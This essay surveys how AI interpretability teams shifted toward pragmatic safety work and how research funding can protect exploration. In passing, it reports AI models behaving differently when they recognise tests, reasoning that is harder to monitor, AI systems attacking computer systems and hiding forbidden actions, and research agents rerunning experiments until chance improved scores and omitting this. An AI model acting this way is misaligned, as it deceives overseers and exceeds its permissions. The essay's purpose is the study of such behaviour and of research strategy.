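The model now misbehaved in about 8% of cases. The ordinary tests had stopped working, and researchers studying the model's internals had repaired them. Nanda concludes that the ambitious work on near-complete understanding contributed nothing to this result, which came from a simple subtraction. Autoencoders did no better than the subtraction, although researchers had hoped they would find cleaner versions of such concepts.

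The 8% is not an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use, because the tests were artificial and the subtraction removed only part of the model's awareness. If the vector also contains something related to misbehaviour, subtracting it could have caused some of the bad behaviour the researchers counted. Nanda and colleagues raise this possibility but doubt it happened here. Researchers can check by subtracting unrelated vectors of the same size.

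The example also favors simple methods, because the researchers already suspected what was wrong and could write a prompt about being in a test. If the model had behaved well for some reason nobody had thought of, they would not have known which two prompts to compare. Autoencoders have done best in such cases, which are also where a complete account of the network would be most valuable.

### Anthropic's team a year later

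In 2025 Lindsey's group had five people. They picked an interesting question about a model and tried every available tool until they understood the answer. They used measurable tasks mainly as a final check, and Lindsey was wary of relying on them earlier. A year later, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's whole interpretability team would put more effort into research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

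One reason is that models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch bad behaviour. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, developers will need tools that look for signs of bad behaviour in a model's internal activity.

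Another reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have misbehaved outside the laboratory. They have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators then want to know what the model was "thinking" and what led it to act. Lindsey's team has put a lot of work into these investigations and explaining the results to the public. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists several investigations from 2026, including an October report on unintended actions by Claude during tests and in the company's own use.

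Lindsey also writes that alignment training often generalises poorly. Anthropic may try to shape Claude's character and find that Claude's behaviour has changed only in narrow circumstances. The team would like to predict this before training starts.

The team still does some basic science on how models think and how they generalise from their training. Anthropic lists recent work on whether Claude has a kind of mental workspace for thoughts that do not appear in its output, and on what lies behind its apparent emotions. Nobody could have predicted what these studies would find, so they count as exploratory research. Anthropic has kept doing such work even though it now wants results sooner from much of its research.

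The team also continues to develop tools. Earlier in 2026 it introduced the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model is using partway through its work. The lens averages, over many pieces of text, how small changes in the model's activity would affect what comes later. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) reported a better version in *Circuits Updates*. It sorts the activity into groups and mostly ignores those that give noisy readings. This was an incremental improvement to a new idea, and it came within months.

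### The argument over pragmatism

In a comment on the DeepMind team's announcement, Ngo objected to how the team now chose its projects. He argued that asking how a project will have an impact, or whether it will produce benefits within ten years, steers people away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. In his view, it is nearly impossible to predict how the biggest discoveries will be useful. Newton and Darwin could hardly have explained how mechanics and evolution would change the world before they had worked out the theories.

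He aimed his harshest criticism at other parts of the field and considered pragmatic interpretability more principled than most of them. But he feared that a new generation of researchers would give up on understanding intelligence without knowing what they had lost.

Someone who appears to be Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, complained in a reply that Ngo had not acknowledged that many people sincerely believe small improvements can greatly reduce the danger. He wrote that the vast majority of progress happens this way, so anyone who thinks the approach could work in AI should lean towards it. Another participant agreed, adding that a complete change of approach might achieve even more or might just waste a lot of time.

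The two sides disagree mainly about whether safety can be built up from parts, and less about the history of science. If ten measures each remove a tenth of the remaining risk, together they remove about 65% of the original risk. But if one deep problem lets a powerful system get around all ten, they may achieve very little. We cannot tell from the record of past inventions which of these cases describes alignment.

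Someone else asked whether curiosity deserved so much praise, since it had also driven much of the progress that made AI dangerous. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had been trying to understand cognition, and that the field put this aside when deep learning offered results that were easier to measure. He conceded that such a theory is easy to fit to the facts afterwards.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thought DeepMind had corrected an old mistake. He had been sceptical of interpretability for years and had left it out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a research agenda he co-wrote. He thought the failure of the ambitious approach was entirely foreseeable. He attributed its long dominance to a culture of "genius worship", especially around Chris Olah, who built up Anthropic's interpretability team and was close to the community's inner circle.

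Hendrycks made his criticism before the results were known, which counts in his favour. But nearly every risky project has early sceptics, and many that fail were still worth trying. Nanda and colleagues believe the ambitious work also produced useful tools. To show that the work didn't deserve the field's favour, Hendrycks would need to compare it with what the same people could have achieved on other research.

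Another critic argues that if teams judge interpretability by its practical results and continue only the methods that do best, they will soon stop treating understanding as a separate goal. Improving a safety measure and learning something important about how a model works are different achievements, and researchers can do either without the other. Studying a model's insides also usually takes extra effort, yet the results have to compete with those of easier methods that ignore the insides.

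The critic's example is natural language autoencoders, an Anthropic technique that trains a model to turn its internal activity into ordinary text. Its inventors warn that the text may describe things that are not in the activity, and that they cannot tell which part of the activity led to which part of the text. Such a tool could help catch bad behaviour and still leave researchers with little idea of how the model works.

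DeepMind's use of tasks that test understanding, such as finding a hidden goal, partly protects exploratory research. These tasks leave room for any insight that quickly leads to a prediction, but an insight that is useful only when combined with several others would still be at risk of being dropped.

### Ngo's history of "pragmatic alignment"

In *What just happened*, Ngo sees the change in interpretability as part of "pragmatic alignment", a culture in which people justified their work by its likely effects on the future and almost never challenged anyone who misused such arguments. He writes that the future could go in so many ways that researchers can always imagine one in which their favourite project helps.

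In his account, this led alignment researchers to speed up the technology that worried them. At OpenAI, Christiano and others had proposed ways of supervising AI systems more capable than people, but in practice the work became training models with human feedback. Amodei, then at OpenAI, argued for larger language models partly because safety researchers needed one that could hold a meaningful conversation about human values. Some colleagues worked on WebGPT, a model that could search the internet, because they thought it would be more honest. ChatGPT reused much of WebGPT's code.

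Ngo tells similar stories about the other two companies. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, moved from OpenAI to DeepMind and in 2020 helped start its first large language model. Anthropic's first paper presented building a general language assistant as a direct way to study alignment.

Researchers also argued that faster progress now would prevent a more sudden jump later. Ngo objects that people made this argument about whichever part of AI they were working on and assumed that something else would hold progress back, an assumption that fails if enough people make it.

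The history has several weak points:

- Ngo infers people's motives, and says openly that he does not take their own explanations as authoritative. Someone who sincerely believed that safety research needed better models would have done many of the same things as someone who only wanted to build them.
- He had accused Amodei of being unwilling to hold back a paper that helped to speed up AI, then withdrew the claim when he saw more evidence.
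- Christiano thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect without human feedback. Ngo disagrees, partly because human raters greatly preferred models that had it. But developers had trained those models to please raters, so the preference may exaggerate the difference.
- Most of the evidence is about human feedback. Ngo praises Anthropic's early interpretability work, especially what it did before sparse autoencoders, so his account of the three companies does little to explain why interpretability teams changed course.

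One reply to *What just happened* suggests that a field can drift towards practical work without anyone being dishonest, because researchers who keep ideas for improving capabilities to themselves become hard to notice. In early 2023 a group of researchers discussed several easy ways to make language models more capable, decided not to write about them, and returned to their theoretical work. They got almost no credit for this, and the group had trouble keeping its staff and raising money.

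### Four explanations

Commercial pressure, short timelines, better objects of study and failed methods could each explain the two teams' decisions, but each explanation leads us to expect different things.

| Explanation | When teams should change | What they should do with the old work | What would single it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial pressure | When rivals or investors press harder | Keep whatever helps the company's products or reputation | Similar teams with nothing to sell carry on as before |
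| Short expected timelines | When researchers come to expect powerful AI sooner | Drop slow projects, even promising ones | Colleagues who expect to have decades carry on as before |
| Better objects of study | When models begin to behave in new ways | Turn any useful old tools on the new behaviour | Teams without access to strong models carry on as before |
| Failed methods | After the methods lose to simpler ones | Drop them only for the jobs at which they lost | Work resumes when someone finds a better method |

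Failed methods explain much of the change at DeepMind. The team cut back on autoencoders after testing them, though it still values them for the kind of discovery they did well. But the failure of one family of techniques does not make the larger aim hopeless, and Nanda and colleagues say they cannot rule out that more ambitious work would succeed with enough time and investment.

This explanation fits Anthropic less well. The first reasons Lindsey gives are new needs, and in June 2026 three researchers on an Anthropic programme still called sparse autoencoders a valuable tool (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026, in *Circuits Updates*). Anthropic may be reluctant to call a method it pioneered a disappointment, but the two teams may also use the method for different purposes.

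Better objects of study help explain both decisions. People had predicted for years that models would recognise tests and change their behaviour, but before 2025 researchers had seen only minor signs of it. Nanda says that the work on Sonnet 4.5 would have been impossible a year earlier. Anthropic's team could not investigate real incidents until some had happened, and it then changed what it studied, as nuclear regulators did after Three Mile Island. Both teams were still exploring, since nobody yet knew much about the new behaviour. However, better objects of study do not explain why DeepMind lost faith in its autoencoder scores in 2024, before most of that behaviour had appeared.

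DeepMind's interpretability team argued for pragmatism partly because AGI could plausibly arrive before slow methods produced results. Amodei also thought time was short, but he concluded in 2025 that researchers should hurry to understand models fully. People who expect AGI soon can support either course, depending on how quickly they think the ambitious work is progressing, and by the end of 2025 DeepMind's team thought it was progressing too slowly.

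The evidence on commercial pressure is the hardest to interpret. Nanda and colleagues deny that they were trying to prove themselves useful to Google and say they have a lot of freedom to pursue long-term work. Employees would probably say this whether or not it was true, but several researchers outside the AI companies had argued for a similar approach before them, and DeepMind's team did not turn to work with an obvious use in Google's products.

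Anthropic's team changed course during the year before the company sold shares to the public, and Lindsey described the change two weeks after trading began. Planning for the sale could have influenced the team. But whether a company cares about safety, sales or both, it needs to find out why an AI agent it sells attacked somebody's computer, so the team's motive can't be inferred from its choice of this work.

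Research groups at universities and non-profits could provide a better test, because many have no product and can download fairly strong models. If they also turned to pragmatic work in 2025 and 2026, commercial pressure would not be needed to explain the change. Early signs suggest they did not, since the estimated number of people working on sparse coding across the field rose in 2025, while DeepMind was cutting back. But researchers may take a year or more to finish projects they began before DeepMind published its results, so the counts for 2026 and 2027 will be more informative.

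## Which funding arrangements preserve exploration

When a company wants results within 18 months, a researcher whose idea needs longer may have to look for funding elsewhere. The idea's chances depend on how long the funding lasts, who picks the projects, and what happens to researchers whose first attempt fails. Economists have tested the effects of some of these conditions, mostly on biologists and on volunteers in laboratory experiments, so applying the results to alignment takes some guesswork.

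### Paying for late success

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) examines how to pay people so that they try a new method instead of repeating a familiar one. In its model, a person works for two periods and either succeeds or fails in each. The familiar method has a known chance of success. The new one is less likely to work at first, but a success would show that it is probably better. Someone who explores tries the new method, keeps it if it works, and otherwise goes back to the familiar one.

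For example, say that the familiar method works half the time, while the new one is equally likely to be useless or to work 80% of the time. The new method then has a 40% chance of working in the first year. Over two years, the familiar method produces an average of 1 success and exploring produces 1.02, so exploring is slightly better. Whether anybody does it depends on the pay:

| How the researcher is paid | Average pay for the familiar method | Average pay for exploring |
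|---|---:|---:|
| $1,000 for each success | $1,000 | $1,020 |
| The same, but a failure in the first year means dismissal | $750 | $720 |
| $1,000 for a success in the second year only | $500 | $620 |

Ordinary pay for results rewards exploration so little that a researcher may not try a new method if it takes more work. The threat of dismissal makes the familiar method the better choice. Basing rewards only on second-year results makes exploring clearly more attractive.

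The order of the results matters too. In Manso's best contract for exploration, someone who succeeds and then fails can earn less than someone who fails twice, because a success followed by a failure suggests that the person used the familiar method. In the example, people who use the familiar method get that sequence 25% of the time, compared with 8% for people who explore.

Researchers also have to believe that the funder will keep its promise, because the funder will be tempted to stop paying after a bad first year. They need quick feedback too, so that they don't waste time on a failed idea. Manso found no general rule about dismissal, because the threat of dismissal discourages both laziness and exploration.

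### The lemonade experiment

*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) tested this theory at Harvard Business School. Volunteers ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds. In each round they chose a location, recipe, colour and price, then saw their profit. In a letter, the previous manager described a strategy that had worked well in the business district and mentioned never having tried anywhere else.

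The best place was outside the school, but a volunteer who moved there had to make big changes to at least two other things just to match the old profit. Moving there and making fewer or smaller changes therefore looked like a failure.

Some volunteers got a fixed wage, some got half of their profits from all 20 rounds, and some got Manso's exploration pay, which was half of their profits from the last ten rounds only. Two more groups got exploration pay, but their game would end after ten rounds if their profits were too low. One of these groups would receive compensation if that happened.

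| Pay | Share who ended in the best location |
|---|---:|
| Half of all profits | 40% |
| Exploration pay, with the threat of an early end | 45% |
| Fixed wage | 60% |
| Exploration pay, with the threat and compensation | 65% |
| Exploration pay | 80% |

The threat of early termination removed most of the benefit of pay designed to encourage exploration. A ten-year grant could therefore produce little extra exploration if grantees had to pass a strict review halfway through.

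Security alone was not enough either. Volunteers on a fixed wage explored a lot, but less systematically. Only 55% carefully recorded their choices and profits, compared with 82% of those on exploration pay.

The experiment lasted about an hour, and volunteers earned an average of $24. A better answer certainly existed, and they could see their profit after every round, two big advantages that most researchers lack. Researchers in China and Singapore have registered a repeat of the experiment, *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*, which the AEA RCT Registry lists as still under way.

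### Hughes investigators

In 1980 the biologist Mario Capecchi asked the National Institutes of Health to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He got the grant and put almost all his effort into the third project anyway. When he applied for a renewal four years later, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007.

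Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) tell this story in *Incentives and Creativity* to show what was wrong with standard grants. Capecchi would probably have lost his funding if the gamble had failed. But the story also shows that a standard grant leaves some freedom to researchers brave enough to ignore their own plan.

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity, gives biologists freedom to explore by funding people instead of projects. It appoints investigators, usually for five years at a time, and normally renews them at least once. The first review is lenient, and investigators who fail a review receive two more years of funding while they look for other support. A standard NIH grant, by contrast, lasts three to five years and pays for a project with results agreed in advance.

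Azoulay and his co-authors compared 73 Hughes investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 biologists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers but still depended on ordinary grants. Hughes investigators already had better records when the institute chose them, so the researchers had to make the groups comparable:

1. They estimated each scientist's chance of becoming a Hughes investigator from such things as field, gender and important papers published since leaving a supervisor's laboratory.
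2. They left out four Hughes investigators whose records were too good for any prize winner to match, and 45 prize winners who had almost no chance of an appointment.
3. They gave prize winners more weight if they resembled Hughes investigators. One with a 50% chance of an appointment counted four times as much as one with a 20% chance.
4. They compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments, which removes any constant difference in ability.

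By this method, the Hughes programme increased the number of papers by 39%. It increased papers in the most-cited 5% by 55% and nearly doubled those in the most-cited 1%. The investigators also moved further from their earlier subjects than the prize winners did.

They also failed more often. Compared with the prize winners, they published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. This figure comes from a simpler comparison that leaves out the fourth step. If the institute had only been picking the most talented people, we would expect fewer failures, so the increase suggests that its researchers were taking more risks.

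Azoulay and colleagues could not rule out that the institute's judges, who read candidates' future plans, are good at spotting people who are about to try something bold. Weighting by past papers cannot correct for that kind of selection. Universities nominated the candidates, though, so adventurous scientists could not simply apply. According to the science blog Nintil, the effect is so large that it may be too good to be true, and a programme for a small elite probably would not work on a much bigger scale.

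The Hughes investigators also had more money, and they published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists. The study therefore tested the combined effect of money, time, freedom, prestige and good advice, and it doesn't show which of these a funder should copy.

### Is a longer grant enough?

In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked professors at large American research universities how a hypothetical grant would change their work, and randomly varied the grant's size and length to separate their effects. Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Those without tenure presumably still had to impress whoever would decide on their next job.

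Realistic changes to a grant's size or length, such as 15% to 30%, altered the chance that a professor would choose a particular strategy by only one or two percentage points. Larger grants made professors slightly more likely to expand their existing projects, whereas drug companies with a windfall turned to more novel drugs.

Myers and Tham make a plausible case that a grant's design affects who applies more than how the winners behave. The average professor in their survey would give up only about $50,000 for an extra year, so a funder that offered less money for longer would attract an unusual group of applicants. However, professors may not know what they would do with a grant, and the survey did not test anything as generous as a Hughes appointment.

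How grants are renewed may matter more than how long they last. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) examined 103,164 periods of NIH funding between 1980 and 2015. They measured risk in four ways, including whether the work led to extreme successes or failures and whether the scientist had moved away from an earlier subject. On these measures, the renewal rate for the riskiest tenth of grants was 4 to 11 percentage points lower than for the safest tenth. The gap was larger for less experienced scientists.

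Novel research, however, was more likely than average to get a renewal. Reviewers seem to like new subjects but dislike uncertain outcomes, so a funder could support many fashionable new topics and very little risky work.

These are correlations, and a funder should sometimes refuse to renew a risky grant that failed. But when risky grants were renewed, patents cited the resulting papers more often than they cited papers from safer grants. Azoulay and Greenblatt take this as a sign that the reviewers were too strict.

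### Letting one person choose

Most public funders ask several experts to score each proposal and then fund those with the highest averages. This works against ideas that divide opinion. A proposal with scores of 5, 5 and 1 has a lower average than one with three scores of 4, even though two of the three reviewers thought it was excellent.

The American defence research agency, DARPA, lets a programme manager decide instead. Its former director Arati Prabhakar believes this is a big part of the agency's success, according to *Fund Organizations Not Projects* (2022), a proposal by the Washington think tank IFP for more independent research organisations. But DARPA, like Bell Labs, is famous for its successes, so its record is weak evidence.

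The best test comes from ARPA-E, an energy research agency modelled on DARPA. Its programme directors choose the projects, but outside experts also score every proposal, so researchers can see which ones a panel would have picked. In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, Goldstein and Kearney (2024) used the agency's internal records from 2009 to 2015 and found that about half of the funded projects had scores too low to win on scores alone. Directors were more likely to choose a proposal if the reviewers disagreed about it, especially if at least one was enthusiastic, or if the reviewers' comments included words such as "creative".

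The low-scoring projects did as well on average as the others on short-term measures such as patents and papers. So the directors took on more uncertainty without an obvious cost, at least early on. Whether these projects led to more breakthroughs is a different question, which the data are too recent to answer. (Kearney works for an investment firm that backs some of the companies ARPA-E has funded, as the paper discloses.)

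The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) reports that the agency's program directors serve renewable three-year terms and must recommend ending projects that fall short of expectations. The short terms give directors little reason to protect a long career at the agency. Unpopular ideas are therefore easier to get funded at ARPA-E, but harder to keep funded if early results disappoint. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute takes the opposite approach, choosing researchers carefully and then leaving them alone.

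A programme also depends heavily on its director. A director with poor judgement could spend three years funding friends or passing trends, and applicants would have no panel to appeal to.

### Lotteries, prizes and focused research organisations

A funder can use a lottery for the hardest choices, so that they don't depend on anyone's taste. It can treat a proposal's scores as a range instead of averaging them. It then funds proposals whose whole range is above the cut-off, rejects those whose whole range is below it, and draws lots among the rest. The proposal with scores of 5, 5 and 1 would at least get into the draw.

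New Zealand's Health Research Council has used lotteries for its small Explorer grants since 2013, and the Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots when it cannot decide between proposals. Most applicants who answered a survey about the New Zealand scheme accepted the use of a lottery. That is useful for a funder worried about complaints, but it is not evidence that lotteries lead to more discoveries. A lottery also doesn't help an idea that every reviewer dislikes, or a researcher who needs a renewal two years later.

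A prize funder describes a problem and pays whoever solves it, so it does not have to choose an approach. Liam Brunt, Josh Lerner and Tom Nicholas studied a century of the Royal Agricultural Society of England's prizes for farm machinery and found that prizes drew more entries and were followed by more patents, and that medals mattered more than money. But judges could watch a plough at work, and exploratory safety research may be harder to assess. Entrants also pay their own costs until they win, so prizes suit people who already have money or whose ideas are cheap to try.

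In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center ran a prize for alignment theory, offering money for ideas on how to elicit a model's latent knowledge. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, although nobody solved the problem. Because there was no test for a full solution, the judges had to reward promising ideas, much as a grant panel does.

A focused research organisation is a non-profit with its own staff, a single technical goal and enough money for roughly five years. It builds tools or datasets that are too big for a university laboratory and too unprofitable for a start-up. Convergent Research, an American non-profit founded in 2021, has set up several. These organisations are too new to evaluate well, and nobody has compared them with similar teams funded in other ways.

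Such an organisation could suit alignment work that needs many engineers, such as building better tests. It would be poorly suited to agent foundations, because its founders have to know at the start what they will build.

### Who pays for alignment research

AI companies fund much of alignment research. The most important other funders include a few philanthropists and the British government.

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, mostly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In February 2025 it invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million. Its staff chose the projects, which would typically last six months to two years. Most of the areas involved experiments on language models, but some were theoretical, and one was for new "moonshots". Unusual ideas could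 therefore get funding, but researchers with long projects would have to persuade the same staff again when their grants ended.

The Alignment Project, run by the British government's AI Security Institute, gets its money from governments, charities and companies. By February 2026 it had £27 million and had chosen 60 projects in eight countries. Its grants range from £50,000 to £1 million. It welcomes theory more than most funders do, and its agenda includes questions from game theory and from the mathematics of what computers can efficiently prove. A project on one of these questions would succeed by making progress on it, and a mathematician can show such progress more easily than they can show that a method will keep working on much stronger AI.

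Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is the closest to the DARPA model. A programme director, David Dalrymple, designed its £59 million programme on guaranteed-safe AI around his own view of what the field was missing. A panel might well have refused to spend so much on one unconventional agenda. But researchers in the programme have to work towards a particular goal, a guaranteed-safe system that does a useful job in a real setting.

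Smaller funds are more varied. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, recommended about $34 million of grants across all its causes in 2025. Several people judge each application, and the fund deliberately favours applications that excite at least one of them, much as ARPA-E's directors did. Manifund goes further and gives individuals their own budgets to spend. The Long-Term Future Fund has supported many independent researchers, often for a year or less. These funds can risk funding somebody unknown, but their grants are often too small to keep a group together.

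AI companies also pay for some outside research. In 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million of grants for work on aligning superhuman systems, and it later gave £5.6 million to the Alignment Project. Anthropic supports the project too, and pays fellows to work with its researchers for several months. Funding through the Alignment Project has an advantage for exploration because a public body, rather than the company, chooses the research.

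Few of these arrangements resemble a Hughes appointment, which provides five years of funding and the freedom to change direction. Many alignment researchers also lack the secure jobs that made longer grants useful in Myers and Tham's survey. For someone who lives from grant to grant, a second year of funding may only delay when they need to show results.

### Few donors and limited access

Alignment research depends on a few donors, which makes its funding fragile. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founders, committed about $160 million within months of opening, some of it for AI safety. The exchange collapsed that November, and some grantees never received what the fund had promised.

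Having few donors also reduces the chance that anyone will back a strange idea. If five funders each have a 20% chance of supporting it, and they decide independently, there is a 67% chance that at least one will. If all five rely on the same advisers, the chance may be little more than 20%.

Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and now that the company's shares trade publicly, this could become a very large source of funding. That would reduce the field's dependence on Moskovitz. But if much of the money went to alignment, outside researchers could come to depend on the share price of a company whose models they are supposed to examine.

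Researchers also need kinds of model access that a donor cannot always buy. Anyone can pay to send questions to a leading model, but customers normally cannot look at its internal activity or change its training unless the company permits it. Outsiders can do both with models that are free to download, which is enough for much interpretability research but not for studying a behaviour that has appeared only in the strongest private models.

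Computing power is easier to arrange, and the Alignment Project can offer it to successful applicants along with cash. But a £1 million grant won't pay for training a leading model, so an idea that has to be tested at that scale will eventually need a company's support. Theorists need much less, as Dovetail's tiny budget suggests. Outsiders can therefore sustain theory more easily than any other kind of unconventional work, though they may also have the most trouble getting anyone to use it.

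### AI agents as research assistants

AI agents could make exploration cheaper by doing the work of research staff. A researcher with an odd idea could then test it without a large grant or a manager's permission. Agents are improving quickly at professional work in general. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave the best models real tasks from their research organisation, Epoch AI, including planning research projects. The models scored an average of 65%, whereas AI had failed every task in an earlier, smaller attempt.

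Agents still did badly at open-ended research in two tests from 2026. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the main questions from two unpublished AI papers and gave each to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a submission to a major conference.

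The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers firmly rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The way the agents failed is particularly relevant to exploration:

- They proposed promising ideas much like those of the human authors, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial sets of data.
- Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course again.
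- When AI reviewers pointed out flaws in the design, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the study.
- Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are also a very small sample. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same problems.

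In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new way of training language models, and compared the results with a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Each model could use 3,000 hours of GPU time. After adjusting for slower training, Sol's method achieved at most 15% of the human method's improvement, and even that seemed to come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not help.

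Both agents then exaggerated what they had done. They repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Sol's report did not mention this. Newer models did better but still did not match the human method, which they had probably seen during training.

An agent can still be very useful to a person who supplies the idea. For example, if a researcher needs ten weeks to build an experiment and two to think about the results, an agent that builds it in one week cuts the total from 12 weeks to three, and the researcher can test four times as many ideas. If checking the agent's work for inflated results takes another three weeks, the researcher can test only twice as many. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a new set of tests, divides the work this way. A scientist provides the direction, and the agent has to carry it out.

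Agents may help incremental research even more than exploratory research. Kirgis and colleagues list several cases in which agents beat people at improving a known measure, such as the speed of training a small language model. One case was the safety problem of using a weaker model to train a stronger one, which suited agents because a program could score every attempt. If this pattern lasts, cheaper labour could increase the amount of exploratory research but reduce its share, because managers would get even more for their money from work with a clear score.

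These tests used models from the middle of 2026, and stronger ones have already come out. If agents could judge on their own whether an idea was worth pursuing, computing power could become the main limit on exploration, and AI companies control much of it.

### The case against protecting exploration

Any arrangement that forgives early failure also keeps bad projects alive. Funders could save money by stopping them sooner, provided they could recognise them.

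A hypothetical fund has $30 million. Each project costs $1 million a year for three years, and one in ten is good. If the fund never stops a project early, it can pay for ten projects and will complete one good one on average. If it reviews each project after a year and stops 70% of the bad ones, it can start about 18. It will then complete an average of 1.25 good projects if the review spares 70% of the good ones, but 0.74 if it spares only 40%.

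Long-term funding guarantees are worth paying for only when early results are a poor guide to a project's value. This is probably true of much alignment theory, where a good idea and a bad one may look the same for years. It is less true of a new interpretability tool, which researchers can compare with simpler tools straight away. A funder that gave both the same five-year guarantee would waste money on the tool.

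Funding that tolerates early failure can also attract the wrong people. Manso's model includes the possibility that someone does no work, and a funder can't tell from an early failure whether the researcher was bold or lazy. The Hughes institute deals with this by choosing scientists who have already published important work. That is harder in a young field with few agreed achievements, where the most freedom might go to people who are good at impressing donors.

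Money for exploratory research could also fund other safety work. A few million dollars might pay for several years of theory or for a team that tests AI agents before release, and good testers are scarce. A funder who thinks careful work on each new model will keep AI safe has a strong reason to choose the testers.

The programme's slow results strengthen this objection. The Hughes investigators' papers did not pull ahead of the prize winners' until four or five years after the investigators were appointed. A donor who expects dangerously powerful AI within three years would have little use for such a programme, however well it worked for biologists.
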